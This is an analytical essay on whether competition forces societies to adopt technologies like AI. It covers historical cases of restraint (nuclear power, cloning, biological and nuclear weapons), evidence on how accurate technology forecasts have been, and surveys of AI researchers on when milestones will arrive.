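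They argue that submarines needed a small group of specialists, whom Russia could train, while electrification needed engineers and suppliers throughout the economy. The Russian military had sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, but still relied on foreign transformers and measuring instruments, which it could no longer import once the war began. The submarine comparison makes it less likely that general backwardness or hostility to new technology was to blame. But the evidence covers only one pair of countries, and poor signals were not the Russians' only problem at Tannenberg.

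A country may also gain from adopting a general-purpose technology it didn't invent. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding argues that leadership in past industrial revolutions went to countries that spread such technologies across their economies, and not necessarily to those that monopolised the inventions. If so, competition puts more pressure on countries to use a technology widely than to be first to build it.

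Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course, and think a military transformation will take longer than the 10 to 20 years that some have forecast. They acknowledge that AI differs from electricity, for instance because some AI systems can act autonomously. Two other differences also point to a shorter delay. Companies can deliver AI over existing computers and networks, whereas electrification required new wires, motors and factory layouts. AI systems can also help adapt software and procedures to AI, but they can't as easily overcome the kind of resistance that kept radios off American warships.

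### When groups can refuse

Competition forces adoption only under certain conditions, one of which is that the groups compete for something they can't do without. The Tokugawa had eliminated their rivals at home. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined in the modern era, although he thinks warnings about national security still move governments. Wiblin notes that fear of a French invasion hardly affects British housing policy. The pressure to adopt AI will therefore differ between uses. A government may feel compelled to use AI in air defence but face no comparable threat if it keeps AI out of its courts.

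Rivalry also depends on who can supply the technology. Milner and Solstad suggest that when a few countries hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to withhold advanced technology, such as the machines that make computer chips. The most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, so a small group of suppliers could probably slow the spread of these systems. That would reduce the pressure on everyone else but do little to reduce competition among the suppliers.

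The advantage must also be large and arrive quickly enough to matter. It is the gain that remains after accounting for accidents, supervision and reorganisation. An AI system that does a job in half the time but makes expensive mistakes may put its users at a disadvantage. The need for a large advantage is one reason to expect that nations could forgo human cloning, which offers them no obvious strategic gain, more easily than nuclear weapons.

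People who refuse a technology but use a good substitute fall behind only by the difference between the two. Suppose one kind of AI system lets its users grow 10 per cent a year faster than people without AI, and a safer kind lets them grow 9 per cent faster. Refusing AI altogether then means a disadvantage of 10 per cent a year, but choosing the safer kind means a disadvantage of only 1 per cent. By the earlier calculation, users of the less safe kind would take 460 years to go from a 1 per cent share to half if everyone else used the safer kind, compared with 46 years if everyone else used no AI. Competition may therefore make it nearly impossible to do without a capability while still leaving a wide choice of designs.

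Oceans protected Japan until steamships arrived, but they give little protection from software. A country can still keep a foreign AI service out of its market. This protects local firms from foreign competition at home but not abroad, and it doesn't stop a hostile state from using AI in cyberattacks or weapons.

### Knowing what is effective in advance

Critics can object that people often identify the "fitter" technology only after it has won. If a technology counts as effective because the societies that used it survived, then the claim that effective technologies survive is true by definition. *Technological Determinism(s) and the Study of War* (2019) warns of a related habit among military historians, who can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing.

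To avoid circular reasoning, someone has to identify the advantage before knowing the outcome, and people have often failed to do this. Ding and Dafoe quote predictions from 1889, 1896 and 1911 that armies would fight with electric shocks, destructive rays and currents that set off distant magazines. Electricity did change warfare, but mainly through communications, lighting and the control of guns. Someone who believed in military–economic adaptationism in 1900 could have correctly predicted that armies would adopt the uses of electricity that worked best, but still misjudged which uses those were and bought the wrong equipment.

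Milner and Solstad assumed that televisions and cash machines would be less useful in a conflict than trucks, railways or power stations. As they expected, the estimated effect of rivalry grew when they removed those two technologies from the data, by about 20 per cent. The test excluded only two technologies, but it is the right kind of test because it doesn't define usefulness by success.

Barnett and colleagues predict that full automation will outcompete AI tools that assist workers. They name the winner in advance, so the prediction is not circular, but whether it is true depends on measurable costs. Researchers could compare similar firms that use each kind of system, counting the cost of errors and supervision as well as wages. If the firms using assistive tools did better, competition would push companies towards keeping their workers.

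## Technologies that were restrained or abandoned

Governments and scientists have held back several technologies that looked valuable. Barnett and colleagues think bans usually only delay a technology. They explain these cases by saying that either a substitute does nearly the same job for nearly the same price, or the technology's advantage is slow to appear.

On this account, countries could restrict nuclear power because they could burn coal or gas instead, and human cloning because it would take many decades to give a country a meaningful advantage. Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test because no conventional weapon comes close in power. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it.

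Some restrictions failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door into encrypted messages. That policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

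All of these governments wanted the technology. The monarchs wanted presses but not heretical books, Britain wanted to keep its machines to itself, and the American government used encryption every day. The cases are good evidence that designs and software are hard to contain once somebody has them, but much weaker evidence about whether people can leave a technology unbuilt.

### How researchers collected cases of restraint

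Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a great deal of medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

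Some of her examples of restraint are only local. American companies have fracked on a large scale, and farmers across the Americas grow genetically modified crops that much of Europe refuses to grow.

Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to investigate. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives results for nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

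The main finding of AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when backed by enforceable regulations. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Scientists have particular influence early on, but a norm that depends on a few respected people can disappear quickly. Climate researchers, for example, avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

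AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. But most of those benefits would be spread across the whole world, so nobody could collect them. The group considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, searched much more widely and reported about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed further analysis. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People abandoned these projects for many reasons, including cost, bureaucratic infighting and treaties. He found only a few cases in which the real reason was concern about risk, treaty commitments,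 international standing or public pressure.

Some of his cases are wrong or doubtful. He includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which did not exist, and attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, though weak batteries explain it at least as well. He also argues that his list is probably too short, because unbuilt technologies leave few records. That is plausible, but all these researchers went looking for restraint, so their lists can't show how often it succeeds. Measuring that would require a list of tempting technologies chosen without regard to what happened to them.

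### Nuclear power

Utilities and energy ministries wanted nuclear power, and nearly everyone who opposed it did so openly. AI Impacts dates the resistance from 1964, when opponents defeated a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last one in 2023. AI Impacts estimates the annual loss for the countries that held back at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives.

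The United States never banned reactors, but AI Impacts says that safety oversight made them ten times as expensive to build. Some of that increase was probably due to high interest rates and badly run projects instead. The group also argues that restraint was self-reinforcing, because building fewer reactors kept the price high, which discouraged further building. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction had been 20 per cent, five more doublings would have cut the cost by about two-thirds, since 0.8^5 is about 0.33.

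France, unlike Italy, chose nuclear power and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. China is building more reactors than any other country. Substitutes made it possible for Italy to reject nuclear power, but they don't explain why France chose differently. Neither France nor Italy had much oil or gas of its own and both could import the same fuels, so politics seems to account for the difference.

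### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. In the 30 years since, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned human. A few doctors and a religious sect announced plans or claimed success. There was never much demand, because infertile couples had other treatments. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and most scientists condemned it.

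Human cloning would also have been dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same general method, having implanted 79 embryos to get two surviving infants. Barnett and colleagues say that human cloning became feasible about a generation ago, but no responsible doctor could have offered it then or could offer it now. They are right that any advantage would be slow to arrive, because a government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait at least 20 years for the clones to finish their studies.

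The Chinese scientist He Jiankui is the only person known to have broken the norm against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2018 he announced that he had edited embryos with the tool CRISPR to make the children resistant to HIV. Three children were born, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, even though such changes could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to hold back.

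But most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened, so editing embryos offers them little. The restraint may also be weakening, since an American start-up called Preventive raised money in 2025 to study whether the technique can be made safe. Neither technology has yet offered anyone a large, quick gain, so their record can't show what would happen if one did.

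### Biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues do not discuss biological weapons, which are a harder case for both sides. The American, British and Soviet armed forces all developed them because they seemed able to kill on a large scale for much less money than nuclear weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

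The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992. AI Impacts regards the programme as the best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thought it could do so secretly. Iraq also made anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

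A treaty without inspectors therefore failed to stop development. But the United States gave up biological weapons while its main rival went on building them, and it suffered no visible disadvantage over the next two decades. Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and generals disliked a weapon that depended on the wind and took days to work. The Soviet leadership evidently judged the advantage differently, so an observer in 1970 could not have predicted from the technology alone whether governments would want it.

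### States that gave up nuclear weapons

Governments have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, by Verfassungsblog's count. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and Libya stopped in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 as its conflicts with its neighbours wound down and apartheid neared its end, and disclosed this in 1993. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory back to Russia.

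These states gave up a powerful deterrent that some of their generals and ministers had badly wanted. The United States had promised to protect several of them, and after 1970 most also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

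Ten countries have built nuclear weapons and nine still have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody prevented the bomb from being built. But if they mean that no country can forgo a weapon this powerful, they are wrong, because most countries that could have built one haven't.

### Could people uninvent the bomb?

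The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that humanity could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, because that ability depends partly on tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, passes from person to person through practice, whereas explicit knowledge can be written down and copied. If nobody designed or made a bomb for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die. Their successors would have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the work.

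MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints the argument with its evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Three years later his Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, and most of their hardest problems had been in engineering. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years to test a copy. Britain had Fuchs and others who had worked at Los Alamos, but still took five years. The British explosive castings shrank unevenly, and engineers filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

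Iraq is a more recent test. By 1991, after some 15 years of trying, it had bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software but had no bomb. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced Iraq to use a harder method of obtaining nuclear material.

These times include making uranium or plutonium, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay came from missing skills. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an experiment that suggests such skills matter less. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information, and they produced a credible design. But they never had to build it, which was the step that had given Britain and the Soviet Union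 so much trouble.

An obvious objection is that people can rebuild a lost skill. The Soviet Union, France and China each developed a bomb in four to nine years without extensive contact with anyone who had already designed a successful one. Anyone who tried later would know from the start that a bomb is possible, and could learn some of the skills from civilian reactors and the explosives industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept these points. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't stop.

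Uninventing the bomb would therefore mean gaining several years of warning if somebody tried to rebuild it. This would be very useful to inspectors, and the advantage could last as long as nobody practised building weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as one part of a larger task that also includes dismantling the institutions and supply of materials behind the weapons.

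An editorial in Nature reports that British researchers argue tacit knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle in biology, whereas with nuclear weapons it is becoming more of one.

### Where restraint is easier, and where AI stands

| Technology | Advantage to a user | Substitutes | Visibility | Capable actors | Controllable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, renewables | High | Dozens of states | Fuel and reactor parts |
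| Cloning and heritable editing | Slow and uncertain | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Low | Many laboratories | Almost none |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons | Low | Many states, perhaps small groups | Few, since microbes reproduce |
| Nuclear weapons | Large | An ally's protection | Moderate | A few dozen states | Enriched uranium, plutonium |
| Advanced AI | Potentially large and quick | Weaker or narrower AI | Mixed | Few can train it, many can run it | Advanced chips |

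No single factor explains why technologies were restrained or abandoned. Human cloning would be easy to hide and needs no rare materials, but it remains restrained because hardly anyone wants it. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but a bomb needs material that only large and expensive plants can make. According to MacKenzie, the workforce building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000.

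Restraint is much less likely to last when many actors can develop a technology. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning restraint in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back for 20 years is 55 per cent with three actors (0.99^60), 13 per cent with ten, and practically zero with a hundred. The harm one defector can do also depends on the technology. A single extra reactor adds little to the danger from nuclear power, but AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

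Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that governments found it easier to abandon projects with long, uncertain development and no profitable uses along the way. They also found it easier when one institution controlled the work or the public was hostile. AI mostly lacks these features. Its advantage is already partly real, since companies earn money from each generation of systems and can spend it on the next.

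AI's inputs are easier to control. NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, though it has repeatedly changed the rules and smugglers have got some chips through. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, so they are hard to hide. But as AI Impacts points out, it may be difficult to tell whether a data centre is training an AI system or updating a search engine.

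Chip controls do little about models that already exist. Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have published the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of some of their models, and anyone can download them. These open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, but nobody can recall them. The Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb after stealing the plans, whereas somebody with suitable computers can run a downloaded model the same day. Restraint on training the largest models therefore has much in common with restraint on nuclear weapons, while an attempt to withdraw a published model would probably fail, as the American controls on encryption did.

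Substitutes for advanced AI are the least certain entry in the table. In a reply to Barnett and colleagues published by the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning powerful systems that keep people involved. Nobody yet knows whether such systems would work nearly as well as full automation.

### Whether the determinist reply can fail

Barnett and colleagues' rule predicts that nobody can prevent a technology whose advantage is quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. But they set no thresholds for those terms, and they classified their cases knowing how each had turned out. A defender of the rule can therefore explain away any successful restraint by saying that the technology had a good substitute, that its advantage was slow, or that it was only delayed. In *No True Scotland*, Maas objects to similar reasoning. He points out that the claim that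 all civilisations developed certain technologies is circular if only societies that developed them count as civilisations.

A determinist can explain why Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons by broadening "substitute" to include the United States' promise to defend them. But if a treaty can be a substitute, a country might also forgo a dangerous kind of AI in return for an ally's protection, and the determinist's rule no longer implies that refusal is hopeless. Sweden's restraint is harder to explain this way, because the country had no formal guarantee of protection until it joined NATO in 2024.

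Even with better definitions, the cases that could refute the rule are the ones whose advantages are most in doubt. People know how powerful nuclear weapons are because the United States built and used them. If every government had given up on the bomb in 1942, historians might now describe it as an expensive scheme that would probably never have worked. Maas says in Verfassungsblog that people often misread abandoned technologies in this way.

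A fairer test would use military and commercial assessments written before anybody knew the outcome. Some researchers would rate each technology's expected advantage and substitutes from those documents, and others would separately record who built it and when. For AI, it would be strong evidence against the rule if several countries could automate most work cheaply and all declined to do so for decades. The AI pauses of 2026 were much too short to be evidence for or against it.

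The rule also allows for long delays. Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials, for example, lasted about 30 years.

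## How accurately technologies have been forecast

Heilbroner believed in a fixed sequence partly because technical progress had always seemed "intrinsically predictable", at least in outline. He admitted that some past predictions were ludicrous, and noted that forecasters of his own day tended to predict functions and lines of research instead of specific machines. But scientists who are willing to make a prediction can still be wrong, and in 1967 hardly anyone had checked how accurate such predictions were. Researchers have since scored several large sets of forecasts.

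Forecasting accuracy depends heavily on what people try to forecast. In 1965, a forecaster could have extended a known trend, such as the price of a transistor, to 1975. She could have predicted the arrival of a named capability, such as a human heart transplant by 1975. She could also have predicted an order of events, such as a heart transplant before anyone walked on the Moon. She could not have predicted an invention that nobody had yet imagined. The fixed-sequence thesis is about order, but nearly all the evidence on accuracy is about trends and arrivals.

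### Extending a trend

The most careful test of trend forecasts comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They use a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, changes by a fixed average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

A shock in one year permanently changes the level from which the next year starts, so shocks accumulate.

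Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes, then extends it $\tau$ years ahead. She will be wrong for two reasons. If each shock has standard deviation $\sigma$, the future shocks contribute a variance of $\sigma^2\tau$. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with variance $\sigma^2/m$, and she repeats that mistake for every year of the forecast, which contributes $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. The total is

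$$\text{variance of the error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$, ten past changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45, so the standard deviation is 0.67. The calculation uses the logarithm of cost, so one standard deviation is a factor of $e^{0.67}$, or about two. If the central forecast is £100, the actual cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between £51 and £196.

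Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five yearly changes before some past date. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple model treats each year's shock as independent, but a good year tended to follow another good year. The model fitted well once they corrected for this, although they had chosen the size of the correction to match the errors. In the example above, the correction raises the factor from about 2 to about 2.4.

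The study started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear electricity out, and for decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The model's good record therefore applies to technologies already known to have kept improving.

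In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would probably keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 panels sold on the world market for around $0.10 a watt, far below the model's central forecast of about $0.27 but within its 95 per cent range.

Even a good forecast of a technology's cost can give a poor forecast of when it will come into use. If the price falls by 10 per cent a year, a price forecast that is wrong by a factor of two puts the date off by six or seven years. The forecaster also has to know how cheap a technology must be before people can use it for a given purpose.

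Many engineers use Wright's law, which forecasts costs from the total number of units produced instead of from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors are usually similar in direction and size. It is therefore hard to tell from accuracy alone whether time or production drives the fall in costs. If production does, the trend was predictable only because people kept buying, and a government that cancels its orders slows it.

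### Whether a named technology arrives

Forecasts of when technologies will arrive rely more on expert judgement. For Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), 82 people answered questionnaires on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. About half of them worked for or advised RAND, the American research organisation that ran the study. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

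The science panel listed 49 inventions that were both needed and feasible within 50 years. Panel members then gave the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member thought an invention had an even chance of arriving, and reported the median. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975.

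The answers could change a great deal between rounds. The median date for drugs that control personality was first 2050, then 2000, and finally 1983. Some of the panel members had changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, from "control" of personality to the widespread use of drugs that change it, and could not tell how much the rewording had affected the date.

Nobody seems to have scored the whole study. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), written for RAND, lists the study's successes, such as artificial organs and automatic translation, and its failures, such as control of gravity, but gives no hit rate. One of the listed successes is oral contraception, but American regulators had approved the pill in 1960, four years before the study appeared. RAND also published a critique of the study's method. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*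 (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. By this measure, about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

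Under this scoring rule, a forecast counted as accurate if four judges rated it 1 and the other four rated it 3, even though 3 meant "not yet". The rule also counted a late invention as a failure in the same way as an impossible one, which matters for anyone who thinks that inventions come in order but on no particular schedule.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They gave some innovations on a separate "less likely" list odds as high as five to one in favour (83 per cent), so they must have thought the hundred innovations on the main list were more likely than that. But Muehlhauser says the 45 per cent success rate is hard to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967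 how likely the same innovations were.

Military forecasters seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast was fully correct if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and qualified the system, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical effects, such as guns and armour, averaged 0.65.

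Some of these forecasts were easy. One, from 1999, was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets, and the US Air Force fitted such lasers to its Predator drones that same year. Some of the failures were unavoidable because the sources contradicted each other. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another predicted that there would be none on the ground or in the air.

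| Forecasts | Counted as correct if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Eight judges gave an average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
| Dated forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | The event came within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 14% |

The 14 per cent comes from an earlier set of forecasts that Kott and Perconti discuss, and the difference in scoring rules probably explains much of the gap. Under the earlier rule, an invention forecast for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti counted it if it arrived at any time up to year 20, even if it already existed when the forecast was made. Forecasters may therefore be fairly good at predicting what people will be able to build within a generation but poor at predicting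 when.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it studied had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in the relevant field did no better than non-experts. *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* (Mullins) checked 435 forecasts and had more encouraging results: all the methods it compared beat uninformed guessing, and forecasts from trends beat expert opinion. Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which would make those forecasts closer to trend forecasts than to guesses about new inventions.

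### Whether forecasters get the order right

None of these studies scores the order of inventions separately from their dates. A forecast can be accurate on one and badly wrong on the other. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each forecast when three inventions will arrive.

| Invention | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1970 | 1994 | 1990 |
| B | 1975 | 1993 | 1992 |
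| C | 1980 | 1991 | 1994 |

Anna has the inventions in the right order, although each of her dates is off by at least 14 years. Ben's dates are all within four years, but he has the order exactly backwards. A judge who checks only whether each invention arrived by 2000, as the judges in Albright's study and in Kott and Perconti's did with their own deadlines, counts all of Anna's and Ben's forecasts as correct.

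The order of inventions could be easier to forecast than their dates if experts misjudge every date by the same amount in the same direction. A panel that expects every invention 20 years too early still puts them in the right order. If its errors vary from one invention to the next, its ordering of inventions that arrive close together will be little better than chance.

Gordon and Helmer's study lists its panels' forecasts in order of median date, so it could be used to test how well forecasters predict the order of inventions. Some pairs are clearly in the wrong order. The science panel expected controlled fusion power before the correction of hereditary defects by modifying genes. Doctors now treat several inherited diseases with gene therapy, but no fusion power station is running. The space panel expected people to land on Mars and return before an unmanned probe left the solar system,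 but Voyager 1 reached interstellar space in 2012 and nobody has been to Mars.

These misses were selected, so they don't give an error rate. Calculating one would require comparing every pair on the lists, and many items would be hard to compare. For instance, weather forecasts became reliable gradually, and most of the later items, such as communication by telepathy, have not arrived at all.

Farmer and Lafond's model can forecast one kind of order, which is when one technology will become cheaper than another. They imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar panels in 2013. If the rival's price never changes and solar's keeps falling at its usual rate, solar should become cheaper after about 11 years. But their formula gives a 22 per cent chance that solar will still be more expensive after 20 years. The order is uncertain even though the forecaster knows both prices and has 33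 years of data on solar.

### What the scores leave out

A hit rate covers only the technologies that forecasters named. If 200 important military technologies had appeared between the 1990s and 2020, and forecasters had correctly named 62 of them, they would have missed more than two-thirds, even with three-quarters of their forecasts coming true. The 200 is hypothetical because Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that their forecasters missed. They consider this a serious limitation, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it never expected as from one that fails to appear.

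Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. Their final list of scientific advances has no entry for the CT scanner, which doctors first used on a patient in 1971. Forecasters interviewed for Time's *The Futurists* in the 1960s also conceded that they could not predict the timing or nature of basic breakthroughs such as nuclear fission.

Vague forecasts, such as "growing role of information", are hard to mark wrong. Kott and Perconti sensibly excluded them, so their score describes only the clearer forecasts. They also removed conditions. If a forecaster wrote that a technology was possible by 2020 given enough progress elsewhere, they scored it as a prediction that the technology would be available by then. This may have made some cautious forecasters look less accurate than they were.

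The forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) explains that professional futurists often write for private clients and have little reason to revisit old work. Successful forecasts also get more attention than failed ones. Newspapers celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014, for example. If 100 people each make ten forecasts, with an even chance of being right on each, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right by luck, and that person's book is the one likely to stay in print.

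### When a forecast becomes a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and chipmakers roughly kept to that pace for decades. Moore's law is probably the most famous successful technology forecast, but the industry also used it as a target. From the 1990s it published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. Equipment makers knew that their customers and competitors were working to the same dates, and they risked losing sales if they were late.

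Nobody knows how much having Moore's law as a target helped chips improve. Chips had improved rapidly for decades before the first roadmap, and Farmer and Lafond found slower exponential trends in plastics and industrial chemicals, so an industry can improve steadily without a famous law to follow. But the roadmaps probably made the pace of chip development more regular. If they did, Moore's law was accurate partly because companies chose to follow it, so we can't infer from its accuracy that they had no alternative.

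Gordon and Helmer's space panel shows how forecasts can fail when a plan changes. Its members largely agreed about the next 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the space specialists expected to keep. Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, as expected. The panel also forecast a temporary lunar base for two people and then a permanent one for ten. But the American government began cutting NASA's budget before the first landing, and more than 50 years after the last Apollo mission, nobody has built either base.

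## The predicted and actual order of AI milestones

Forecasts of AI milestones can be checked for order as well as dates. Since 2016, Katja Grace and her collaborators have run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, repeating many of the questions each time.

### The survey questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, in which 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker. They answered in May and June 2016. Each researcher saw only some of the list, so as few as 24 people judged some milestones.

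Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in how many years a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. They asked others for the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years, such as 10 or 50. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that fitting and averaging both involve judgement calls.

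The two kinds of question produce different dates, though they should produce the same ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those asked for years put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The milestones would still come in the same order if the wording doubled every date.

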